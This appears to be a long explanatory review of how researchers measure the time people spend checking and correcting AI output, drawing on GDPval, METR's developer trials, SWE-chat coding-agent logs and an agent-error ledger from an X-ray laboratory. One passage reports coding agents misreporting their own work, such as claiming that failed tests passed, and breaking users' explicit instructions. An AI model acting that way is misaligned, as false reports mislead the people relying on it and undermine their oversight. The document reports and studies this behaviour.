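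In both experiments the chatbot explained another system's predictions. An assistant that can revise its own advice may be more useful for repairing errors. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) tested such an assistant on graduate admissions decisions. The assistant pointed out where its assessment differed from the user's, discussed those points and could change its suggestion. The results suggest that this can improve accuracy and help people rely on the AI more appropriately, but the study was exploratory.

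To isolate repair, researchers could add the group suggested earlier, in which users start with a fixed answer and then discuss it with the AI. The AI would have to be free to revise that answer, and researchers could check the transcripts to see whether users noticed a mistake themselves or the AI corrected it unprompted.

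## Counting the time that checking and repair take

Besides the time it takes to repair errors, users spend time looking for them, even in answers that turn out to be right. Claims about how much faster AI makes people often leave out this *checking time*.

### What reviewing does to a hundredfold speedup

In 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, including accounting, nursing and film editing. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models could complete the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. That figure compares the time a model takes to produce a draft with the time an expert takes to do the whole task, and excludes the time someone would need to read the draft.

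Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, also estimated the time needed by an expert who gets a draft from the model, reviews it, and does the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time the expert takes to review the draft, *w* is the share of drafts that are good enough, and *H* is the time the task takes by hand. On the 220 public tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per draft, and graders preferred its draft to a human expert's 39% of the time. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast as without AI.

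An expert could instead keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough. At a 39% success rate, this takes 1/0.39, or about 2.6, drafts on average. Each draft takes 113.5 minutes to produce and review, so the total is 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working without AI. This calculation treats every new draft as an independent try. Patwardhan and colleagues think it is too pessimistic, because experts would improve their instructions and get quicker at reviewing. But Kelly and colleagues found that models tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions, which would make the calculation too optimistic.

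Under either strategy, asking for a draft saves time only if *w* is above (*M* + *R*)/*H*, or about 28%. GPT-4o's *w* was below this level, so using it would have slowed experts down.

In later GDPval results, the best model beat or tied with the expert about 74% of the time. The table shows how this would affect the speedup, assuming GPT-5's drafting time for every rate from 39% upwards.

| Share of drafts good enough | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
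|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 1.12× | 1.39× |
| 74% (best later result) | 1.85× | 2.63× |
| 90% | 2.63× | 3.20× |
| 100% | 3.56× | 3.56× |

The 74% isn't strictly comparable with the 39%, because the formula requires wins alone. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, notes that the public GDPval leaderboard lists the two measures separately. Still, a draft that ties with an expert's own work is presumably good enough to use.

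Even a perfect model could speed up the work by a factor of at most 3.56, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each draft. If the model were also instant, the limit would be 3.7. Halving the review time instead would raise the limit to almost 7. The 109 minutes is the average time graders took on their first look at a task, and people who set the task themselves might need less.

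The 1.12 figure also depends on the strict rule that the expert throws away every draft worse than an expert's own. Other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts, most often as acceptable but subpar. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid the task only in those cases, they would work about 2.2 times as fast, though some of the finished work would be worse than their own.

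But the formula treats review as perfect. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts catastrophic, or roughly 2% of all its drafts. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of such mistakes.

Recorded working times are better evidence than a formula. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports times on the same 220 tasks for experts working without AI and experts using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7. The experts with AI took about 23% less time, even counting the time they spent writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The quality of their work apparently didn't suffer. According to an AI judge, another model, GLM 5.2, matched or beat the unaided experts' work about twice as often as it matched or beat the work of experts with AI.

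Different people did the tasks in the two conditions, so the 23% could partly reflect differences in skill or working speed. But these experts used much stronger models than GPT-5, and their speedup was still near the bottom of the range.

### Time saved and errors let through

Time alone is a misleading measure because the easiest way to save it is not to check. In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Solomon Shalom Lijo gives an example in which two analysts receive the same AI draft with two wrong figures. One checks the draft, fixes both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, accepts it without checking and finishes in 6. The second analyst finishes 28 minutes sooner, but if each wrong figure later takes someone more than 14 minutes to sort out, skipping the check takes more time overall.

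Lijo therefore proposes reporting two numbers together:

time saved = 1 − (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI)

excess escaped errors = share of finished work with an error when people use AI − the same share when they don't

The number of extra escaped errors per task is negative if fewer errors escape with AI. The comparison is easy if AI saves time without adding errors, or adds errors without saving time. When people are faster but make more errors, the decision depends on how long an escaped error takes to deal with. The *break-even time* for an error is the minutes saved per task divided by the extra escaped errors per task. For example, if AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, the break-even time is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes, so AI is worth using if an escaped error takes less than ten hours to deal with.

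The measure works well on an experiment with management consultants that Dell'Acqua and colleagues first reported in 2023. The experiment used GPT-4, so it provides little evidence about current models. The researchers chose one task that looked like ordinary consulting work but GPT-4 handled badly. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts.

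| Consultants | Average time | Correct answers | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | |
| With GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | 49 minutes |
| With GPT-4 and prompting advice | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | 47 minutes |

Consultants given GPT-4 and prompting advice finished 11.5 minutes faster than consultants without AI, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Checking and repair would use up the time saved if they took about 47 minutes per additional wrong answer (11.5/0.245). The consultants given advice were also faster and less accurate than those who had GPT-4 without it.

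Doing the whole task by hand took less than 47 minutes, so AI would still have saved a little time overall if a colleague had noticed each wrong answer immediately and redone the task. But finding the wrong answers requires checking the right ones too, and that time also counts. If the client acted on a wrong answer, the 47 minutes saved would hardly make up for the harm. On other tasks, which GPT-4 handled well, consultants with AI were about 25% faster and produced better work, so there was no such trade-off.

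AI can also improve people's work while slowing them down. Lijo cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5 points higher on reasoning. In this situation, AI is worth using if the harm from an error exceeds the break-even amount, but the published results don't include the error rate needed to calculate that amount.

The measured number of excess escaped errors depends on how thorough the audit is. If auditors miss half the errors in both groups, the measured excess is half its true size and the break-even cost is twice as high as it should be, which makes AI look more worthwhile than it is.

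### How long it pays to check

Lijo also offers a mathematical model of how long a worker should spend checking. Suppose that a draft contains an error with probability *p*. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − *e*^(−*V*/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. This formula comes from search theory, which a US Navy report set out in 1946. If κ is 5 minutes, a worker finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15, so each extra minute achieves less than the one before.

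Repairing an error takes *r* minutes, and an escaped error costs *c* minutes later on. Finding an error therefore saves *c* − *r* minutes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that it turns up an error, multiplied by this saving, is more than a minute:

*p* × *e*^(−*V*/κ) × (*c* − *r*)/κ > 1

The best time to stop is when the two sides are equal. This gives

*V* = κ × ln(*p*/*p*\*), where *p*\* = κ/(*c* − *r*)

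If *p* is below *p*\*, the worker shouldn't check at all. If checking takes 5 minutes (κ), a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error takes up 600 minutes, *p*\* is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

The worker keeps checking until the chance that the draft contains an undiscovered error has fallen to *p*\*. Checking a worse draft takes longer, but the worker stops at the same level of risk. So in the model, workers who adjust their checking to the error rate let through the same share of errors with a better AI as with a worse one.

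| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors that escape | Checking time of a user who believes the rate is ten times lower | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% | 4.3 minutes | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% | none | 2% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

Cutting the error rate from 20% to 2% saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, plus some repair time, but the client receives just as many errors. The finished work improves only when the rate drops below 0.85%, by which point the worker has stopped checking.

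If links to sources or automatic tests make errors easier to find and cut κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, *p*\* falls by half, and so does the share of errors that escape. For a draft with a 10% chance of an error, the best checking time also falls, from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. A developer who wants users to send out fewer errors may therefore do better to make a model's output easier to check than to make it slightly more accurate.

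### What the model of checking assumes

These results depend on several assumptions:

- A draft contains at most one error that matters.
- The chance of finding it follows the formula above.
- A repaired draft has nothing else wrong with it.
- The worker knows the error rate and wants to minimise total time, including the time an escaped error costs other people.
- The worker decides in advance how long to check and doesn't stop on finding an error.

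The main result doesn't hold if the detection formula has a different shape. Lijo tried two other shapes, and in both the share of escaped errors changed with the quality of the model. The formula clearly doesn't fit the task of checking a list of figures. It always leaves some chance of a missed error, but Ruth can look up all 20 figures in her brief and be finished.

Letting the worker stop at the first error has a smaller effect. With the same costs as before, 0.60% of drafts go out with an error when 30% start with one, compared with 0.84% when 2% start with one. A better AI then leads to slightly more escaped errors, because the worker more often reaches the end of the checking time without finding one.

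The model also leaves out false alarms, which add time and can introduce errors. Lijo has tested some of its predictions on AI reviewers but not on people.

The assumption that users know the error rate is probably the least realistic. Users see only the errors they catch, and a model's mistakes are hard to predict. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Few users will do this before they stop checking.

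### Why over-trust looks fast

The last two columns of the table describe a user who thinks the model makes a tenth as many errors as it does. When 10% of drafts contain an error, this user spends about 12 minutes less per draft than a user who knows the true rate, partly because they make fewer repairs. Timing only the work would therefore make them look more productive. But 8.5% of their drafts go out with an error, compared with 0.85% for the other user. At 600 minutes lost per error, the extra errors lose them about 46 minutes per draft, which leaves a net loss of almost 34 minutes.

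Trusting the model too little does less harm than trusting it too much. A user who thinks the model makes ten times as many errors as it does loses about 7 minutes per draft, nearly all of it to unnecessary checking. Too much trust is worse because a missed error does far more harm than a few extra minutes of checking. If missed errors did little harm, neither misjudgment would matter much.

A user who expects fewer errors never checks for longer than one who expects more, and so never catches more errors. This holds for any formula for the chance of finding an error in a given time, though the exact numbers depend on all the assumptions.

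Over-trust could explain why the consultants with GPT-4 were faster and more often wrong. But Lijo points out that participants in an experiment may lose little by giving a wrong answer, so checking less could be sensible even for someone who knows how often GPT-4 fails. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by telling some participants the model's true error rate on the task and penalizing others more for wrong answers. If people checked more when told the error rate but not when the penalty was higher, over-trust would be the better explanation.

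### When someone else pays for the error

At work, people who save time by not checking AI output are often not the ones harmed by its errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, by Lingxiao Huang, Wenyang Xiao and Nisheeth Vishnoi, models this conflict between workers and their employers. In the model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to the AI without checking the result, or give it to the AI and check. Workers who detect an error redo the task by hand.

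In the basic model, workers never mix these approaches on similar tasks, because if one task is worth handing over, so is the next. A small change in a worker's skill or the AI's accuracy can therefore make the worker switch abruptly from doing everything by hand to handing everything over and checking nothing.

A better AI can therefore lead to worse work. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative values, the worker is right 75% of the time by hand and the AI is right 65% of the time. A right result instead of a wrong one is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. Doing the task by hand raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1.4 units to the worker. If doing it by hand takes 1 unit of effort, and the worker is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile, they will do the task by hand.

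If the AI's accuracy improves to 70%, doing the task by hand is worth only 0.7 units more to the worker than using the AI. That is less than the effort of doing it by hand, so the worker gives the task to the AI and doesn't check the result. The employer then gets right results 70% of the time instead of 75%, and this rate would recover only once the AI was right at least 75% of the time.

The worker in this example has an unbiased view of the AI but cares less than the employer does about getting the task right. Overestimating the AI makes the problem worse, because more workers then hand over tasks they would do better themselves. The employer generally gains when workers who are good at spotting errors use AI.

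To show how their model could fit real data, Huang and colleagues use 38 radiology cases that one clinician read both with and without an AI's output. Success meant getting all 14 possible findings right.

| | Cases fully right | Average time compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 17 of 38 | 100% |
| AI alone | 14 of 38 | close to zero |
| Clinician with AI | 15 of 38 | 68% |

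With the AI, the clinician saved 32% of the time but got two more cases wrong. On these figures, the AI was worth using only if avoiding one error was worth less than the time it takes to read about six cases unaided, which seems unlikely in medicine. But a difference of two cases could easily be due to chance.

The model also implies that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, despite spending over 90% of the assisted time on checking. That result assumes the clinician handed the case to the AI and then checked its answer. The clinician may instead have read the scan in the usual way and glanced at the AI's output, in which case most of that time wasn't checking. To measure checking time, researchers need to record what people are doing as well as how long they take.

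### How METR's developers spent their time

METR's early-2025 trial did record this. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each, and the researchers randomised AI access for each task, as in METR's later trial. When developers could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

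Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. People's impressions that AI saves them time are therefore weak evidence that it does, even after they have used it for many hours.

The researchers labelled what developers were doing in screen recordings, of which 84 hours were usable. When AI was available, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and were idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting for it took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

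Reviewing and cleaning up AI output can't explain the whole slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing and cleaning up take 9% of the longer time, or about 11 minutes. Without them, the task would still take 108 minutes. But the AI's errors probably took up more than 9% of the time. Testing and debugging counted as a separate activity, and some of the code that developers debugged must have come from the AI. Developers also lost time to errors when they asked for suggestions they then rejected.

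There was no sign that the slower work contained fewer errors, which might have made it worthwhile. The closest measure of errors that developers missed is the time they spent fixing their code after a colleague had reviewed it. Where the data include this time, Lijo calculates that it averaged 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 minutes without, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

### What the 19% leaves open

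Lijo's reanalysis of METR's published data reproduces the 19% exactly and shows that the same data also support a figure of 24%. The 19% is the typical proportional change per task, which counts short and long tasks equally, while the 24% is the change in total hours.

These two measures can give opposite results. Suppose AI lengthens one task from 10 minutes to 20 and shortens another from 200 minutes to 120. Tasks take 10% longer by the first measure (the geometric mean of the ratios 2 and 0.6), but total time, the second measure, falls by a third. An employer who wants to know how many hours AI will save should use the second.

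The estimate is also very uncertain because the study had only 16 developers. METR's range for the slowdown is 2% to 39%. A method designed for small numbers of participants gives a range from just below zero to 42%, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down at all is weaker than the headline result suggests.

The trial shows even less about how often AI helped. Lijo calculates that AI could have saved time on from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is so wide because developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long that task would have taken the other way.

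Suppose two tasks took 1 and 3 hours with AI, and two similar ones took 2 and 4 hours without it. If the 1-hour task would have taken 2 hours by hand and the 3-hour task 4, AI helped with both. If the 1-hour task would have taken 4 hours and the 3-hour task 2, AI helped with only one. The recorded times are the same either way. An average slowdown of 19% could therefore mean that AI made nearly every task a little slower, or that it saved some time on many tasks but lost more on a few very slow ones. If a few tasks caused the slowdown, developers would gain a lot by learning which tasks to do without AI.

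The result is also dated. Becker and colleagues warned that it might not apply to later models or to developers less familiar with their projects. METR's late-2025 trial suggested a speedup, although its estimate was unreliable.

Checking time still needs to be counted when tools get faster, because some of it falls on other people. The early-2025 trial measured the time of the developers who wrote the code but not of the colleagues who reviewed it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites activity records from 22,000 developers in which time spent on code review grew several times faster than individual developers' gains.

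## Estimating correction from records of real use

Trials are expensive, and METR found that many people now refuse to do part of their work without AI. But transcripts and file histories from ordinary work can give a rough idea of how much users correct. Researchers can count how often users objected to the AI's work, measure how much of it survived, log who made and who caught each error, or ask the users.

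All these methods miss the errors that nobody noticed. Suppose two teams each corrected their AI 10 times in 100 tasks, but the first team's AI made 10 errors and the second's made 40. The first team caught every error and the second missed 30, yet their records show the same number of corrections. A fall in corrections from one month to the next is also ambiguous, because the AI may have improved or its users may have stopped checking.

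### Counting users' objections

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands for a programmer, leave unusually full records. Researchers who study these records count *pushback*, a user's reaction against something the agent did or claimed. Under the rules in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a user pushes back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work, interrupting it or changing its direction because of what it did. Giving the next instruction or adding information the agent could not have had does not count. These rules help separate error detection from elicitation, though it can be hard to tell a correction from a change of mind.

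In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions that used Anthropic's agent Claude Code, users pushed back on about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent on another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic researchers had reported in their own study of agent use.

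A second analysis, which included some of the same sessions, found far fewer objections. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined an early release of SWE-chat with other public logs, for a total of 20,574 sessions. A language model searched them for episodes in which a user objected to the agent's work, and a second pass discarded almost half of the candidates because the conversation did not support them. In command-line sessions, like those in SWE-chat, about one episode remained for every 20 user messages.

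The gap between one in 20 and nearly one in two comes largely from the counting rules. One episode can contain several objections, and Tang and colleagues preferred missing an episode to including a doubtful one. To compare its own pushback rate with a published one, a company has to use the same rules.

The same study reports that 91% of the fixes visible in the transcripts came after the user pushed back. In 6% of cases the user took over, and in 3% the agent corrected itself. The 91% is not the share of an agent's errors that users catch, because the study counted an episode only if the user had objected. This mostly excluded errors that agents found and repaired before anyone complained. The transcripts show a fix in only 9% of the 16,118 episodes. In the rest, the user may have accepted a repair without comment, fixed the problem by hand or given up.

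Transcripts also miss repairs made outside the chat. If a programmer spots a wrong line and retypes it in the editor, the transcript contains no objection to count. Tang and colleagues point out that this hides small coding mistakes more than it hides ignored instructions, which people tend to complain about. This difference may be one reason 38% of the episodes involve an agent breaking an explicit instruction and only 18% involve faulty code.

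In 23% of episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a test had passed when it had not. The share of such episodes grew between early 2025 and April 2026, even as the number of episodes per message fell. These figures include only misreports that users noticed. A user who believed a false report had no reason to object, so the transcript would look like a success.

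### Following the code that survives

The share of code that users keep also indicates how much they correct. The SWE-chat logs link each session to the code the programmer saved, and record whether a person or the agent wrote each line. Users kept 59% of the code the agents produced, discarded about 30%, and rewrote only about 3% by hand. Agents rewrote the other 8% or so, typically because a user had objected. Most of the repair that these logs can detect was therefore done by discarding code or telling the agent to redo it.

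Programmers may discard working experiments they no longer need, and some of the code they keep is wrong. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the projects before and after each change, and compared sessions by who had written the saved code.

| Who wrote the saved code | Share of the agent's code that survived | New security flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | | 0.12 |
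| The user and the agent | 56% | 0.15 |
| The agent (at least 99%) | 65% | 0.47 |

Users kept more of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything, but that code also had about three times as many new security flaws as code that users and the agent wrote together. Baumann and colleagues say that users could have kept more because the code was better or because they checked it less. The security results make the second explanation more likely, but they don't settle it, because people may hand over different kinds of projects completely, and the scanner finds only flaws it has rules for. Users pushed back about equally often in every kind of session, but those who left the writing to the agent may have been objecting to how the program behaved without reading its code.

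The survival rate also depends on whose sessions are in the data. It rose from 44% in the first release of SWE-chat, in spring 2026, to 59% by September. Agents may have improved, but the data also grew from about 200 projects to more than 700, and sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code became much more common. Users keep more of the code in those sessions, so the average could have risen even if no agent got better.

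### What software companies report

Google says AI now writes 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024. Developers then review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share measures how much code AI writes more than how useful that code is, because a reviewer who changes one line in a hundred may have prevented a serious failure or only adjusted the spacing.

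Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Steering could mean pointing out a bug, but it could also mean choosing between two good designs or explaining what to build next, so the 88% is better treated as a rough upper limit on the share of changes in which someone corrected the AI. It doesn't measure how much correction each change needed. The other 12% went through without that involvement but may still have contained errors.

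*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) gives a small example of correction by rejection. Google left the model to work unattended for 11 hours on one of the company's own projects, and human reviewers rejected four of its six optimisations. The other two shipped, and one of them cut a slow step by about 40% in long sessions. Google published this to promote a new model, so the result is unlikely to be typical, but even here it depended on people choosing which changes to keep.

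None of these figures measures how good the work would have been if nobody had corrected it. Researchers need a score for the model working alone, and FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, comes close to providing one. It grades AI-written code changes on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model.

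On these tasks, the best model in the comparison fell short of what a maintainer would accept about half the time, which leaves a lot for users to correct. The benchmark does not measure how much work that would take, and a rejected change might need anything from a new variable name to a complete rewrite. Its tasks are also probably harder than most everyday requests, so a smaller share of ordinary changes may need correcting. Maintainers can accept faulty code, so a mergeable change may still contain an error. Cognition and Anthropic both sell coding tools and so have an interest in the results, although a score below 50% does little to promote those tools.

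### An error ledger from an X-ray laboratory

The most detailed record of who catches errors comes from physics. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory that used a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. One scientist directed a team of AI agents that mapped how tiny rods pack together in thin films. A lead agent passed instructions to four specialist agents. One ran the instrument, one analysed the data, one chose where to measure next and one drew live plots. The three experiments took more than 50 hours of active work.

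The researchers kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents themselves. A language model then searched the messages for moments when someone showed an earlier claim or action to be wrong. It traced each correction back to whoever had introduced the error, and noted who first caught the error and who reported fixing it. A link between messages counted only if the model confirmed it in at least two of three checks.

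| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that someone caught | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Introduced by the scientist | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Introduced by an agent | 77 | 137 | 121 |
| Origin not found | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| First caught by the scientist | 17 (20%) | 14 (9%) | 26 (18%) |
| First caught by an agent | 70 (80%) | 148 (91%) | 117 (82%) |
| Agents' errors first caught by the scientist | 15 of 77 (19%) | 12 of 137 (9%) | 26 of 121 (21%) |

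The agents caught most of the 392 errors, including many of their own. They also caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors, such as a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. The scientist was the first to notice 57 errors but reported only one fix in all three experiments. An estimate based only on who edited the code would therefore miss nearly all of the scientist's contribution to correction.

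The scientist caught 14 errors in the second experiment, down from 17 in the first, but the scientist's share of the catches halved because the agents caught 148 instead of 70. Luthra and colleagues suggest that this increase came partly from the lead agent's smaller working memory in that session, since the specialists corrected many of its statements about their own programs. When agents make more mistakes and correct each other, the person's share of the catches falls even if the person catches just as many.

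The ledger also gives every error the same weight. In each experiment, between 32% and 41% of the corrections changed only what someone believed, not the code or settings. Some of the scientist's catches mattered much more. In the third experiment, the scientist had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting without checking whether it had any effect. The scientist then saw on a live plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and the agent that chose the measurements found the fault in its program. In another case, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong structure.

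The labels seem reliable enough for these broad patterns. Two OpenAI models reviewed all 392 corrections. One confirmed the full account of 84% of them, and the other 79%. A human reviewer confirmed 18 of the 21 they checked. But the results come from one scientist using one set of agents at one instrument, so other teams could divide the work very differently.

### Estimating what nobody caught

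Over the three experiments, the scientist was the first to catch 53 of the 335 errors known to come from agents, or 16%. This is the scientist's share of the errors that somebody noticed, not a catch rate. If the agents made another 100 errors that nobody noticed, the scientist caught only 12% of the total. The 16% also doesn't show how much worse the experiments would have gone without the scientist. The agents might have caught some of the 53 errors a few minutes later, while others might have wasted hours of instrument time.

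One way to estimate how many errors went unnoticed is to have two people audit the same finished work separately. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second auditor found half of the errors that the first found, so probably finds about half of all errors, which puts the total at about 30. Together the two found 25, so they missed about 5. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many animals live in an area from the number they catch twice.

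The calculation assumes that the auditors work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, both auditors will miss them and the estimate will be too low. Using two AI auditors makes this more likely, since different models often fail on the same questions. Still, auditing even a small sample this way provides an estimate of how many errors there were to catch, which a ledger or a pushback count doesn't provide on its own.

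### Time savings that count unnoticed errors as successes

Transcripts can also be used to estimate, with little effort, how much time AI saves. METR did this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It had a language model estimate, from a summary of each session, how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the person spent and found that AI made people between about 1.5 and 13 times as fast on these tasks. It considers these figures a soft upper bound on the real gain.

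The method favours users who overlook errors. The model had instructions to count work as successful if the user moved on without complaint, and as worth nothing if the user rejected it. Suppose a feature would take two hours to write by hand, and two people each get a faulty version from an agent in 30 minutes. The first doesn't notice the fault and moves on, so appears to have worked four times as fast as by hand. The second notices, spends another 30 minutes getting it fixed, and appears to have worked only twice as fast.

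Some checking time is also missing, because METR estimated working time by adding up the ten-minute periods in which the user typed at least one message. If someone reads the agent's code for half an hour without typing, the estimate may leave out most of that time. It is a fair measure of the time people spend instructing agents but a poor measure of the time they spend reviewing.

The model's estimates of how long the work would take by hand are also rough. METR had only 34 human estimates to compare them with, and the model's were typically off by a factor of two or three, usually too high. When staff estimated their own speedups for a few days, every answer was lower than the figure from the transcripts. The person with the highest figure usually had more than two agents running at once, which leaves less time to check each one. The study did not audit the finished work.

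Epoch AI has applied METR's method to 7,524 changes that developers merged into OpenAI's Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026. Someone had to accept each change, so abandoned work isn't counted as a success. But the project combines all the edits in a change into a single entry when it is merged, so the list of merged changes doesn't show how many attempts or corrections each one took.

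### Why new tasks inflate the savings

Even with perfect time estimates, METR's figures would overstate how much more useful people become, because AI changes which tasks they choose to do. METR calls this *task substitution*. Suppose an analysis would take a researcher eight hours by hand but takes four with AI. The researcher spends the other four hours using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken 36 hours by hand. The day's work would have taken 44 hours without AI, so the researcher seems to be 5.5 times as fast.

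But without AI, the researcher would never have spent 36 hours on a dashboard. If the dashboard is worth as much as two hours of ordinary work, the researcher produced ten hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, a gain of 25%. The time-based figure is so much higher because people do more of the tasks that AI makes quick, and the calculation values each one at the full time it would take by hand.

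People commonly seem to use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. For one METR employee, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time that tasks would have taken without AI. If that work had no value, the employee's speedup would fall by almost half. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work done with Claude would not have happened without it.

People also choose to use AI where they expect it to do well. A transcript study leaves out the tasks they did without AI, perhaps because they knew its work would need too much correction. The study can therefore make the AI look more accurate, and users' corrections less important, than they would be across the whole job.

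### Asking users what AI is worth

To get around task substitution, METR asked people about the value of their work as well as its speed. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how long they would have taken to produce equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

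The median reported speedup from AI was 3 times, while the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times across three questions. Task substitution would produce this gap, but people may also have found the value questions harder to answer. Answers to two of the value questions did not match, even though METR had worded the questions so that they roughly should.

All of these answers are opinions, and METR's early-2025 trial had shown how wrong such opinions can be. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Seven people claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

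A gain in value also combines the model's contribution with the user's. A programmer who says that AI doubled the value of their work may have accepted good code or fixed bad code. A survey could try to separate the two by asking how much the work would have been worth if the person had submitted the AI's first version unchanged. The answers would still leave out errors the person missed, but they would give a rough idea of how much value users think they add themselves.

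### The verification burden

Surveys can also ask about the *verification burden*, the working time people spend checking and fixing AI output. A low figure could mean either that the AI makes few errors or that people rarely look for them. Lockey and Gillespie found that many employees have relied on AI output without evaluating it, and these employees would truthfully report no burden for that work.

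People probably also estimate this time poorly. Colleagues spend some of it, and they may not record correcting someone else's draft as time spent on AI.

A company that sells an AI model benefits if a survey shows that correcting AI output is a light burden, and it can get that result by asking whether people spend "most of their time" doing so. A company that sells software for reviewing AI's work benefits if the burden looks heavy, so it can ask whether people "ever" correct AI output.

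Better questions would be about a particular task. Just after people finish a task, an employer could ask how many minutes they spent checking, what they found and whether they changed anything, and then have someone else audit a sample of those tasks. If people who report little checking also leave more errors in their finished work, their light checking is a sign of over-reliance. If their work is as accurate as everyone else's, they may have been using the AI for tasks it does well.

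## Medical advice to people who cannot judge the answer

Someone without medical training who asks a chatbot about a headache often can't tell whether the answer is right. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the Oxford trial, which tested how much chatbots help such people.

### The trial and its two outcomes

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency (A&E), and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

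The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults in late 2024 and asked them to imagine they were the patient. Participants chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it replies), or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

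The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions. The paper shows the control group's scores only in a chart, so this report takes them from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

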